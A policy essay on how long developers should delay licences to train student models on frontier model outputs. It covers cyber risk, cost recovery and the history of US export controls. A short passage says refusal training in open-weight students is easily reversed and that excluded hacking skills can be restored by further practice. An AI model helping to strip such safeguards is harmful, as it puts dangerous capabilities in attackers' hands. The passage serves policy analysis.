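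Preparation may also work differently for fraud, because people learn to be suspicious partly by encountering fraud attempts. While few criminals can use a closed model, banks have time to change their procedures, but the public may not learn much. Since ordinary customers can already buy access to highly fluent closed models, a training right would add less danger in persuasion than in hacking. There is no good basis for putting a number on D in this area, and using the number for software would be a mistake.

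### Keeping dangerous skills out of a student

Excluding dangerous skills from a licence, as the Sequoia proposal suggests, would allow a shorter lag if it worked. A seller could try this by letting the student model learn everything and training it to refuse dangerous requests, or by removing the dangerous material from the outputs the student learns from.

Refusals offer little protection in an open-weight student, because AISI finds that people who have a model's weights can often reverse such training easily.

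Removing the material is more promising, but how well it works depends on how much the dangerous skill overlaps with useful ones. Hacking is so close to ordinary programming that a model trained under a licence covering programming would learn part of the dangerous skill even if the training data contained no examples of attacks.

Some evidence suggests that the rest of the skill can be left out. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 in early 2026, the model was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, produced only two working exploits, and those worked only after Anthropic had switched off some of the browser's protections. For a time, a leading model could program well and find flaws but could rarely turn a flaw into an attack. Anthropic predicted that this would not last very long, and it ended soon afterwards with Mythos Preview.

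A developer can close such a gap on purpose. Axios reports that Z.ai improved GLM-5.3's ability to find flaws by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. A student that never saw its teacher's attacks would probably start out as a weaker hacker, but it could practise this way without the teacher. In OpenAI's experiment on reasoning traces, a light round of practice sharply raised the students' scores on cyber tests. A company or government with enough chips could download a student whose licence excluded hacking and add the missing skill itself.

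Exclusion therefore gives cybersecurity defenders some extra time, perhaps a few months against a capable developer and longer against a small criminal group. But it also makes student models less useful to defenders, because a model that cannot find flaws cannot help fix them. A seller might exclude only exploit writing, but defenders also use that skill to work out which of many reported flaws need urgent attention.

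Biology looks easier to separate from what most licensees want. Handling a virus and writing accounting software have little in common, so a student model trained under a licence limited to programming should learn hardly any laboratory knowledge. The experiment by the AI company CTGT is consistent with this: students trained on a teacher's financial reasoning did not pick up its political censorship. A licence for general scientific reasoning would be harder to make safe. The student's base model may also have learned dangerous biology from its original training data, and excluding the subject from the teacher's outputs would not remove that knowledge.

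A seller could test an exclusion before relying on it by training two student models from the same base model, one on the full set of outputs and the other on a set without the excluded subject. It would then give both the same further training in that subject, in a secure setting, and measure how long the second student took to match the first. If that took only days, the exclusion would hardly justify a shorter lag, but if it took a well-equipped team half a year, the exclusion would be about as useful as a six-month delay for that skill.

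### Defenders who want open models

Supporters of open-weight models reply that delay also harms defenders. The July open letter from NVIDIA, Microsoft and many other companies argues that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models with comparable capabilities to detect threats, simulate them and respond. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that this need is real, since the security team had to turn to a Chinese open-weight model. The signatories acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including modified versions that are hard to trace.

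AISI found that one long run of its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the cheaper models did not get as far. At about a dollar a run, a small charity or a town council could afford to test its own network every night. But jyn points out that fixing flaws is not getting cheaper the way finding them is. The charity or council would still need somebody to make the repairs, and Murphy and Stone's trailing-edge organisations are short of such people.

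The letter's standard of comparable capabilities is weaker than it sounds, because any open-weight model an attacker can download is available to defenders the same day. To get ahead, defenders need capabilities that attackers don't yet have. A public release can't provide that, but programmes such as Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak can, by giving selected defenders early access to frontier models. For this reason, jyn, who worries about GLM-5.3 far more than Lambert does, opposes a general ban on the strongest closed models and would instead restrict them to approved organisations.

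Defenders have a stronger case for a short lag when the student model stays private. A security company allowed to train on a frontier model early could build a small, cheap model for checking hospital networks and run it only on its own servers. Hospitals would get the protection months sooner, and attackers would have no weights to download. Defenders' needs are therefore a good reason for a short lag on private students that verified security companies train, but a poor one when the student's weights are public.

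## How long developers need to recover their costs

A lag also protects the developer's income. If a licensed student model could undercut its teacher model within weeks, the developer would have less reason to spend billions of dollars on the next model. The cost-recovery period, R, is the time a developer takes after release to earn back most of a model's cost.

Developers recoup "a significant fraction" of a model's enormous training cost in the few months after its broad release, according to Dean Ball, a policy writer and former White House adviser on AI (*35 thoughts on what has happened and what America should do*, June, quoted in Willison 2026). After that, he argues, competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Ball was attacking government restrictions on new models, which use up some of those months, but the same reasoning supports a lag on training rights. It also affects when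 the lag should start, because a lag that began when a few selected partners got the model could run out before the developer had sold much access to it.

### What a single model earns

AI companies publish accounts for the whole business, not for each model. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates how much OpenAI earned while GPT-5 was its main model. All three work at Epoch AI, which has commercial relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-5 was the main model for 127 days, from 7 August 2025 until OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. They estimate that OpenAI took in about $6 billion in that time and spent about $4 billion on computing to serve its users, leaving a gross profit of $2 billion, or roughly 30% of revenue. Salaries, marketing and administration used up nearly all of that profit.

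Sevilla and colleagues estimated GPT-5's development cost at about $5 billion, based on OpenAI's research spending in the four months before the model's release. On this estimate, GPT-5 earned back 40% of its cost before OpenAI replaced it. At the same rate of $0.5 billion a month, full recovery would have taken ten months.

Ball's "significant fraction" therefore looks right, but these figures suggest that OpenAI had not recovered most of the cost by the end of GPT-5's life. The estimate is rough because the revenue includes all of OpenAI's products and some of the research will also have helped later models. Google shortened GPT-5's life with Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model that had arguably overtaken it within about three months. A lag on training rights would not have prevented this competition.

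Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a company can lose money every year while each of its models makes a profit. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and brings in $200 million the next year, while the developer spends $1 billion on its successor. The company loses $800 million that year, although the first model has paid for itself. Dubach explains in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* that the argument requires every model to return about twice its training cost, and that open competitors threaten it by shortening the time a developer can charge a high price for a model. Even that return may not be enough, because at a gross margin of 40%, $200 million in revenue leaves only $80 million to cover the $100 million training cost.

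Anthropic's accounts for 2026 look much healthier than OpenAI's for 2025. They became public on 26 October, when Anthropic filed the prospectus for its stock-market listing. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion and computing costs of $5.6 billion, which left $6 billion after computing. Those costs seem to include training as well as serving customers, because computing costs exceeded revenue in late 2025, when Anthropic was projecting a gross margin of about 40%.

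In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic nearly earned back its computing bill for the previous six months, before salaries and other costs. The first-half total in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) implies a bill of about $3.3 billion for the first quarter, and revenue figures from the research firm Sacra imply roughly another $3 billion for the last quarter of 2025. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, notes that the second quarter also brought the company's first operating profit. Operating profit is what remains after all research spending, including research on models that customers cannot use yet.

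These are totals for a company whose revenue had grown fourteenfold in a year, so they don't give a clean value for R. But they suggest that R can be much shorter than GPT-5's ten months, perhaps half as long when demand is booming. A range of five to ten months seems reasonable, though it is based on two companies in two unusual years.

### Does the profit stop when rivals catch up?

Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about fiftyfold a year. At that rate, customers can buy the same performance six months after release for about a seventh of the original price. Developers' costs fall too, which is why Ben Thompson of Stratechery expects them to keep making money from older capabilities. But OpenAI's costs did not fall fast enough in 2025 to maintain its adjusted gross margin, which dropped from 40% to 33%.

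But customers do not all leave at once. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% in the third, according to Sacra. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown to a rough patch in which users disliked several Claude models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Williams raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is close to saturation. Whichever is right, revenue still rose by more than $5 billion in a quarter when the company's models had lost ground. In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) includes this kind of loyalty in a formal model, where the first company to release keeps more than half the market because customers find switching burdensome. Qi assumes this advantage rather than measuring it, but Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is consistent with it.

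Licensed students would probably compete for the most profitable customers. Free ChatGPT users accounted for between 40% and 50% of OpenAI's serving costs in 2025, and a startup selling a cheap coding model has no reason to pursue them. Margins on paid requests are much higher than the company-wide figures. *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of more than 70% for Claude Opus 4.7. A student that took 5% of a developer's revenue could therefore take more than 5% of its profit.

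### Nordhaus's patent model

Economists have long studied the same trade-off in patents. In *Invention, Growth, and Welfare* (1969), William Nordhaus asked how long a patent should last. A longer term encourages more invention but restricts the use of each invention for longer.

Suppose an inventor finds a way to make a $10 lamp for $8. While the patent lasts, the inventor charges other manufacturers $2 a lamp to use the method, so the shop price stays at $10 and people buy a million lamps a year. When the patent expires, competition pushes the price down to $8 and sales rise to 1.2 million. Until then, 200,000 people a year go without a lamp that costs $8 to make and is worth between $8 and $10 to them. They lose about $1 each on average, or $200,000 a year in total. The inventor's $2 million a year is a transfer from buyers to the inventor, not a loss of this kind.

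The prospect of that income pays for research, and an inventor who expects more of it will search harder and find bigger savings. But each extra year of protection adds less incentive than the one before, because people value distant income less. If they discount the future at a rate r, a patent lasting n years is worth a share

1 − e^(−rn)

of what a permanent one would be worth. With r at 10% a year, that is 63% for ten years, 86% for twenty and 95% for thirty. Extra research also brings smaller and smaller savings. Eventually another year of protection costs the public more in restricted use than it gains in new inventions, and Nordhaus's best term ends there.

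Several of his assumptions fail for frontier models. He assumes the lamp method keeps its value for the whole patent, but GPT-5 had a successor after four months, and open-weight models typically match a new closed model in about seven months. Protection that outlasts the product adds nothing to the incentive to develop it. Unlike a patent, which keeps out every imitator, a lag on training rights keeps out only the companies that would have asked for a licence.

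A lag also differs from a patent in that it doesn't restrict ordinary use, since anyone can buy a frontier model's answers from the day of its broad release. It does delay student models, some of which would be new products that other developers could build on. Nordhaus's model treats each invention as independent of the others and leaves out the loss from this delay. It also assumes that inventors do research only for the income from the invention itself. AI developers have other reasons to continue. Sevilla and colleagues point out that even an unprofitable model can attract customers and investors.

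The basic trade-off survives if one replaces the discount rate with the speed at which competition erodes a model's profit. Suppose monthly profit halves every h months. The first licensed student appears L + S months after release, when a share of the model's lifetime profit equal to

2^(−(L + S)/h)

is still to come. The table takes a student time of three months and two illustrative values of h, one close to GPT-5's life and one twice as long.

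| Lag L (months) | Profit still to come, h = 4 | Profit still to come, h = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 59% |
| 6 | 21% | 46% |
| 9 | 13% | 35% |
| 12 | 7% | 27% |

The student would take only part of the remaining profit. When profit fades quickly, the first six months of lag protect another 38% of it from licensees, and the next six protect only 14%. The student time also matters, because the developer has those months to itself even if L is zero. If R is ten months, a seven-month lag would keep licensed students off the market until the developer had recovered its costs. If R is five months, a two-month lag would be enough.

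### Guan's one to three years

*Towards a Balanced Framework of AI Distillation*, a 2025 presentation by Guan from the University of Hong Kong, proposes different rules for distillation depending on its purpose. A company that wanted to clone a model and compete with it directly would need either a contract or a compulsory licence, which the developer could not refuse. Under that licence, the company would pay a usage-based royalty for about one to three years and nothing afterwards. Non-commercial research would be broadly exempt, and student models that add something new without replacing the teacher could be royalty-free. Guan would ban distillation that relies on hacking or breach of contract.

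One to three years is very long for this industry, about three to nine times as long as GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model. After one year a free open-weight model will usually have matched the teacher, so by the time the clone cost nothing, few companies would still want it. Guan calls the framework tentative and bases the term on judgement rather than data on costs or product lives. He expects it to be longer in the United States, shorter in China, and very short or absent in many poorer countries.

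But the one to three years is mainly a payment period. A licensee could start training immediately and pay over time, which is a much lighter burden than waiting three years. The royalty would be hard to collect on an open-weight student, though, because nobody can measure how much people use a model on their own machines, so the developer would have to charge in advance.

### Paying instead of waiting

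A developer that loses money when a student arrives early should be willing to accept the early student for a large enough fee. Suppose a model earns $500 million a month at release, its profit halves every four months, and a private student will capture 5% of the profit that remains when it appears. With no lag and a student time of three months, about $1.7 billion of profit remains when the student appears, and the developer loses about $86 million. With a six-month lag, it loses about $30 million. An extra fee of $56 million would therefore compensate the developer for waiving the six-month lag. A licensee should pay that fee only if it gains more than $56 million from starting early.

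The ordinary price of using a model includes no such compensation. Nathan Lambert estimates that two Chinese companies together took up to 400 billion tokens of output from Claude, which would cost $10 million at $25 per million tokens. A seller of training rights would have to charge separately for them, and charge much more if the buyer planned to publish the student's weights, since anyone, not just the buyer, could then compete with the teacher.

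Apple already pays for a right of this kind. MacRumors' *Apple Can Create Smaller On-Device AI Models From Google's Gemini* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, says Apple has "complete access" to Gemini in its own data centres. Apple can use Gemini's answers and reasoning to train small models that run on its devices without an internet connection. The Decoder's *Apple gets full Gemini access* says Apple is paying for what Chinese companies allegedly do in secret.

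*Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* gives the price as $1 billion and describes it as cheap, given that Google pays Apple $20 billion a year to be the iPhone's default search engine. The $1 billion is a fifth of OpenAI's estimated cost of developing GPT-5. It also covers the use of Gemini in Siri, so the price of the training right alone is unknown.

The deal shows that a frontier developer will sell even reasoning traces if the terms suit it, apparently without making the buyer wait for an older model. It is weaker evidence that a developer would sell to a rival. Apple wants models for its own phones, whereas a company such as Reflection AI would offer a student model trained on Google's to the same businesses that buy from Google. Google might ask a price that no startup could pay, or refuse to sell. A lag would then have an advantage, because a small company can wait more easily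 than it can raise a billion dollars.

A licensing fee also cannot replace the part of a lag that exists for security. The developer receives the fee, but if a hacking skill spreads too early, the harm falls on hospitals and businesses outside the contract. A higher fee does not give them more time to install their updates.

### Training on other people's work

Many people feel little sympathy for developers who want time to recover their costs, because those developers trained their models on books, articles and code without asking the authors. Guan calls this the "clean-hands" problem and thinks it weakens the moral case for an absolute ban on distillation. The complaint also led to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement over pirated books, which BestHub's *Anthropic Files Confidential IPO Prospectus, Targeting a Trillion‑Dollar Valuation* describes as the largest in American history.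 The settlement equals about 9% of the company's revenue for the first half of 2026.

The objection is a good answer to a developer that claims a permanent moral right to its model's outputs, but it is not a good reason to set the lag at zero. The cost-recovery argument is about whether anyone will pay to build the next model, which does not depend on how the developer behaved when it built the last one. Free distillation would not compensate the authors either, since it would only pass the value of their work from one AI company to another.

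A fee could help compensate authors whose work was used to train models. Guan suggests collective licensing, in which a single body collects royalties for creative works used in training and distributes them to the creators. A government that required developers to sell training rights could direct part of the price to such a body. Developers would then keep less of each fee and, if they also had to pay for their own training data, would need longer to recover their costs. Compensating authors could therefore justify a slightly longer lag or a higher price.

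## How export controls have set and moved a technological lag

A delayed training right would be new, but governments have often kept a technology from some users until a later date. The United States restricts exports of powerful computers and chips, briefly planned to restrict the weights of closed AI models, and licenses the companies that sell satellite pictures. Only the satellite rules have specified a length of time. The others set a performance level, so the lag depended on how fast the technology improved and how often officials changed the level.

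### Supercomputers and the two bounds

Until the mid-1980s, the Commerce Department controlled the sale of nearly all computers to communist countries. Personal computers ended that policy, because factories around the world made millions of them and nobody could track where they went. In January 1985 the department lifted its controls on the first PCs but kept them on supercomputers, which only a few American and Japanese companies made. At first the American and Japanese governments controlled a list of about ten named machines. In 1991 they replaced the list with a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), calculated from a computer's hardware. Office workstations soon passed that threshold and were regulated as supercomputers, and in February 1994 the threshold rose to 1,500 MTOPS.

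A year later, the Commerce and Defense departments sponsored a study of where to set the export control threshold next. In *Building on the Basics*, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) looked for a range of workable thresholds between a lower and an upper bound.

The lower bound is the power of the best computer that the government cannot realistically keep from a determined foreign buyer. Goodman and colleagues judged this by a machine's size, the number sold, the number of makers and dealers, and whether a buyer could enlarge a modest model by adding processors. If a hostile country could build a better computer itself, that computer set the lower bound instead. In mid-1995 they put the bound at about 4,200 MTOPS.

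The upper bound depends on what a hostile country might do with the computer. For each military use, the researchers asked practitioners for the least powerful machine that would still do the job. The job often had to be done quickly. For example, taking a week to break a code may be useless if the message is needed within 24 hours. The researchers also had Defense Department data on about 600 research and testing uses. Many of these needed less than 1,000 MTOPS, so controls could no longer prevent them. Above the lower bound, they found one cluster of uses starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and another at about 10,000.

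A threshold below the lower bound would burden American companies and discredit the controls without stopping anyone, while one above the upper bound would allow uses that controls could still prevent. The study compared four ranges.

| Threshold (MTOPS) | What Goodman and colleagues expected |
|---|---|
| 4,200–5,000 | Controls everything controllable, but soon goes out of date |
| 5,000–7,000 | Gives up very few further military uses and can last through 1996 |
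| 7,000–10,000 | Frees computers for acoustic sensors, radar imaging and infrared tracking |
| 10,000–15,000 | Also frees computers for military weather forecasts, unmanned aircraft and simulated nuclear blasts |

The lower bound rises every year as uncontrollable machines get more powerful, while the upper bound tends to fall as programmers find methods that need less computing for a given task. Goodman and colleagues expected the lower bound to reach about 7,600 MTOPS in 1997, which would take it past the start of the first cluster. Controls could then protect only the more demanding uses, and the upper bound would jump to the next of those. If the lower bound passed the last important use, no threshold would make sense, because any level low enough to deny that use would be too low to enforce.

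Once the bounds cross, the hostile country can do the dangerous work, and export controls can no longer prevent it. Goodman and colleagues thought this had already happened with basic nuclear weapons design and most codebreaking. They warned that the government "should not delude itself" that its policy was slowing uses that the controls did not really cover.

Their lower bound relied on a guess that a new computer stayed controllable for two years, because its market took up to that long to mature. One year looked more realistic for some workstations, and on that assumption a threshold between 5,000 and 7,000 would start to go out of date in 1996. They therefore advised the government to repeat the exercise at least once a year. A follow-up study from the end of the decade, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, found the controls "still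 viable, although much weaker than in the past". It had difficulty identifying uses that were extremely important, that a hostile country would really pursue, and that controls could still hold back.

### Seven increases in eight years

The government did not review the threshold every year. From 1996 it set separate thresholds for different groups of countries. The later rows of the table give the thresholds for China, Russia and similar destinations. For four years, buyers with military connections faced a lower threshold than civilian buyers.

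| Date of change | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

Between early 1994 and early 2002, the civilian threshold doubled about every fourteen months on average, but it moved in jumps. It stood still for three and a half years after January 1996, then rose 27-fold over the next two and a half years. While a threshold stands still, computers keep getting faster, so the best one a foreign buyer can get without a licence falls further behind the best one on sale. Each increase then removes much of that lag in a day. A foreign buyer's lag therefore depended heavily on how recently the threshold had risen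 when they ordered.

Before any of these increases, an appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called static supercomputer thresholds obsolete and favoured a smoother method, indexing the permitted level of performance. The appendix did not represent the main panel's views. The government kept to fixed numbers, so each change had to be argued for and decided separately.

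Congress's audit office, GAO, examined those arguments repeatedly and found them weak. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticised the Stanford study on which the government had based the 1996 increase. According to GAO, the study lacked evidence that the computers were uncontrollable and did not assess how countries of concern could use them. The second complaint is largely fair, because Goodman and colleagues based their estimates on what American practitioners needed, and scientists with poor hardware sometimes manage with less. GAO could not assess the July 1999 increase, because the government had justified it by calling the computers "widely available" and "uncontrollable", and neither term had a clear definition in law or regulation.

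GAO's *Export Controls* (March 2001) found that the government had not adequately justified the increase to 85,000 MTOPS either. The government had argued that foreign buyers could get the same power by linking many small computers into a cluster. The law required the president's report to address all the military uses of computers at the new level, and GAO objected that it did not.

The last increase in the table had a more basic problem. A 1998 law required the president to show to what extent foreign countries could already supply computers with performance between the old and new thresholds. This requirement reflects the idea of foreign availability, which is that a control is pointless if a rival can get a comparable item elsewhere. Under the export regulations, a formal assessment determines whether non-American sources offer items of comparable quality in large enough quantities to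 make the control ineffective. In his December 2001 report, the president predicted that ten companies would soon sell servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors, which would reach about 190,000 MTOPS.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that auditors called the ten companies and found that only Unisys was making such a server by May 2002. Others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to make one because they saw little software and no market for it. A market research firm had recorded no shipments in the first quarter of 2002. Unisys is American, so there was no foreign availability in the ordinary sense of the term.

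The prediction had come from a computer industry trade coalition that asked for a higher threshold in August 2001. Its members told officials that such servers would flood the market by early 2002 and that foreign competitors would take the sales if the limit stayed. The Commerce Department never formally assessed foreign availability. Its officials told GAO that the industry had made its case informally and that they had looked at the manufacturers' websites.

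The government's best defence, which the State Department pressed in its reply to GAO, was that buyers could link ordinary machines into a cluster as good as a supercomputer. If so, it would hardly matter whether Unisys was the only company selling the big server. But a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had concluded that a cluster did not provide the same capabilities as a single large machine. Whether a cluster is good enough depends on the task. Goodman and colleagues found that clusters could handle about two-thirds of the research and testing programmes they examined, but not work that needed processors to exchange data rapidly and constantly, or a computer small enough to fit in an aircraft.

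MTOPS did not measure this difference, so the law treated two machines with the same rating alike, even though one might be far better at the military task in question. By 2006 the government had switched to weighted teraflops, but GAO again found, in a report published that June, that the President's justification for the new threshold did not fully address legal requirements.

### Chips for China

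American policy on advanced chips used to keep competitors behind by a roughly fixed lag. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described this "sliding scale" approach in a September 2022 speech, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*. The United States tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead, so it could sell competitors older technology as its own improved. Sullivan rejected this approach, arguing that some technologies, including advanced logic and memory chips, were now so fundamental that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The next month, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to restrict sales of the best AI chips to China.

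A lag of a couple of generations is a vague rule, but an official can apply it. When a company launches a new chip, the one two generations back becomes eligible for sale. Sullivan's rule has no point at which the threshold can be relaxed, because any relaxation makes the lead smaller than it could have been. The threshold can only stay where it is or get stricter until somebody changes the goal.

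Generations are also a poor unit for AI models. Nvidia brings out a new family of chips every year or two, so a lag of two chip generations is long enough to matter. But OpenAI released GPT-5.1 about three months after GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 a month later. Developers also decide which releases get a new number, so they could choose the length of a two-generation lag.

President Trump changed the goal on 8 December 2025, when he announced that American companies could sell Nvidia's H200 chip and AMD's MI325X to China. The government would take a 25% fee, according to JD Supra, a legal news service. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse a licence for such a sale, but it would now judge each application on its merits if the chip stayed under two limits.

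One limit is a total processing performance (TPP) of less than 21,000. TPP is roughly how many trillion operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. The H200 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900. The other limit is on how fast the chip can read its memory, and both chips are below that too. BIS seems to have set the TPP limit to fit these two existing chips, with almost no room above the MI325X.

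Supporters of the sale presented the H200 as an old chip, and press reports at the time put it about 18 months behind Nvidia's best. Critics compared it with what China could make. Under a plan Huawei published in September 2025, its first chip with about the H200's processing speed, the Ascend 960, would not arrive until the end of 2027, so the sale would give Chinese companies such a chip almost two years before their own industry could supply one. Both sides could be right, because supporters were measuring how far the H200 trailed the best American chip and critics were measuring how far it led the best Chinese one. A chip's lag behind the American frontier does not show that selling it is harmless if the rival has nothing comparable.

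The ceiling has no schedule for revision, so the best permitted chip falls further behind the American frontier with every new product. BIS (2026) defended the decision by quoting Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, who said that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology", but the rule leaves any such changes to future decisions. The rule does keep one test of foreign availability, under which BIS will consider applications for certain exports case by case if a foreign-made product that BIS does not control performs the same function.

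BIS set other conditions besides the chip's age. An exporter may ship to China at most half as many of a given chip as it ships to American customers. It must show that the sale will not delay American orders or use up factory capacity that American buyers need. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples of each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen the people who will use the chips remotely. These conditions limit how much computing power China gains, since the power of a data centre grows with the number of its chips.

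The policy of allowing chip sales to China at a lag led to less than a year of trade. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, citing three people with knowledge of the matter. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter. In November it announced that it was no longer shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

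Chinese companies could also get round the physical controls by renting time on restricted American chips in another country's data centre. BIS closed much of this gap only on 19 November 2026, four years after the first restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that gives companies with Chinese headquarters more than 12 million TPP of computing (about 760 H200s). Linked data centres count together, and those already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. BIS also required licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it feared that buyers there would pass them on. The January policy on direct H200 sales seems to remain in force.

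### Closed weights and the open frontier

On 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule was mostly about chips, but it also restricted the export of weights for closed AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted models whose weights anyone could download, as well as closed models less capable than the best of those. As downloadable models improved, the exemption would have covered more capable closed models without anyone revising the rule.

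The exemption applied the idea of foreign availability to AI. If a Chinese company can already download a better model, stopping it from getting a weaker one achieves nothing. Whenever a developer, American or Chinese, published the weights of a stronger model, every weaker closed model would become free to export. The supercomputer thresholds, by contrast, needed a presidential decision each time the technology advanced.

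At first the exemption would have made no difference. The largest well-known open-weight model was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens of training data. At six operations per parameter per token, its training took

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations,

well under the limit of 10²⁶. A closed model no better than Llama would probably have been under the limit as well. The exemption would have started to matter once open-weight models overtook closed ones from above the limit. From then on, a closed model's weights would have stayed under control for as long as open-weight models took to match it, lately about seven months.

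An official would still have had to decide when one model was less capable than another. If BIS had compared models by general ability, the release of Kimi K2 Thinking would have exempted the weights of Claude Opus 4, which was still better at hacking. Requiring the open-weight model to be better at everything would have avoided this, but then the exemption might rarely have applied. MTOPS had the same weakness, but it matters more for AI models because their skills vary so widely.

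BIS never had to make that choice, so the exemption, though promising in design, has no record of use. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, exporters did not have to follow most of the rule until 15 May 2025. Two days before that, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. The announcement was only a press release, which the law firm Pillsbury says left companies to decide for themselves how much risk to take. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of GAO whether the press release counted as a rule. BIS did not formally remove most of the framework, including the control on weights, until the November 2026 rule on remote access.

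### Satellite pictures

The clearest American example of a lag measured in time is a licensing rule for satellite photographs. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) licenses American companies that photograph the Earth from space. Around 2001 it began to let them sell pictures with a resolution of about half a metre, sharp enough to tell a car from a lorry, but the licences required them to hold their sharpest pictures for 24 hours before delivering them to customers.

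A one-day delay was sensible because it removed much of a picture's military value but little of its commercial value. A general who wants to attack a column of tanks needs to know where it is now, and by tomorrow it will have moved. A city planner or an insurance company can usually wait until tomorrow. The delay gave less protection to a fixed target such as an airfield, which is in the same place the next day.

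NOAA later used a longer delay for a new level of sharpness. In 2014 it allowed the company DigitalGlobe to sell pictures with a resolution of about 30 centimetres, starting six months after the satellite that took them, WorldView-3, began operating. The delay applied to the capability as a whole, so once the six months were over, customers could buy pictures taken that day.

In 2020 the government replaced its case-by-case conditions with three tiers based on what else a customer could buy. A satellite belongs to the first tier if foreign companies already sell substantially the same pictures, and its operator faces few restrictions. It belongs to the second tier if only other American companies sell such pictures. The government can order operators in this tier to temporarily stop or limit their work, for example during a war. The third tier is for satellites whose pictures nobody else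 sells. The government can add temporary conditions in this tier for one year and extend them to a maximum of three years.

Because of the time limit, a temporary condition on a satellite lapses unless an agency makes a case for extending it, whereas a supercomputer threshold stayed in place, however outdated, until the president raised it. In August 2023, three years after the tiers took effect, NOAA announced that it had removed 39 temporary conditions from American licences.

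A test of availability with no such deadline can fall years behind the market, as an older rule did. The Kyl–Bingaman Amendment, a 1996 law, forbids American companies to sell pictures of Israel that are more detailed than those commercially available elsewhere. The permitted sharpness should have improved whenever foreign companies improved theirs, but NOAA left the limit at two metres until 2020. French satellites had been supplying half-metre pictures since about 2012. NOAA moved the limit to 40 centimetres after a campaign by archaeologists who used satellite pictures to study sites in Israel and the Palestinian territories.

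In 2001, officials who controlled supercomputer exports wrongly believed that certain foreign products existed. Officials who controlled satellite exports overlooked foreign products that had been on sale for eight years. Both groups had a formal standard for foreign availability but no routine for measuring it.

### What carries over to model outputs

Officials can test availability far more easily for AI models than they could for computers. In 2001 they had to predict which companies would build a large server. An agency can now download an open-weight model and test within days whether it matches last winter's closed models, as CAISI and AISI already do. It can count a model as available only when the weights are public, without relying on forecasts.

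The agency should also expect biased claims to come from different companies. Computer makers wanted to sell, so they exaggerated how available foreign equivalents were. Under a training right, sellers of frontier models may prefer a long lag, which gives them reason to understate how good the free models are. Companies that publish open-weight models tend to overstate how good their models are, as DeepSeek did with V4 Pro. If the agency relied on either group, it would repeat the mistake of 2001.

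The limits on chip numbers would work poorly for model outputs, because text can be copied. A company that gives half its H200s to a partner has half as many left, and an exporter can stop shipping, as Nvidia did in November. By contrast, at about four bytes per token, the 400 billion tokens in Nathan Lambert's upper estimate of copying from Claude come to 1.6 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A licensee could copy the drive for a hundred other companies and still have all of the text. A cap on tokens can therefore limit how much the first student model learns, but not how many other models are trained on the same text.

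GAO noted in 2002 that the United States had been unable to monitor how buyers in countries such as China used many of the computers it had sold them, even though inspectors had a large machine to look for. Monitoring how a model was trained would be harder, because nobody can inspect a model and reliably list the texts that trained it. An auditor would have to depend on the licensee's own records.

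Before a licensee receives anything, though, the seller of outputs has more control than a computer maker ever did. By Goodman and colleagues' criteria, a closed model is highly controllable because it has one supplier and nobody can use it without that supplier's help. The remote-access rule of November 2026 is closer to this situation than the older chip controls, because it regulates a service based on who ultimately receives it. A lag on training rights would also have to depend on the ultimate recipient, or a company that had to wait could buy its training data through a reseller.

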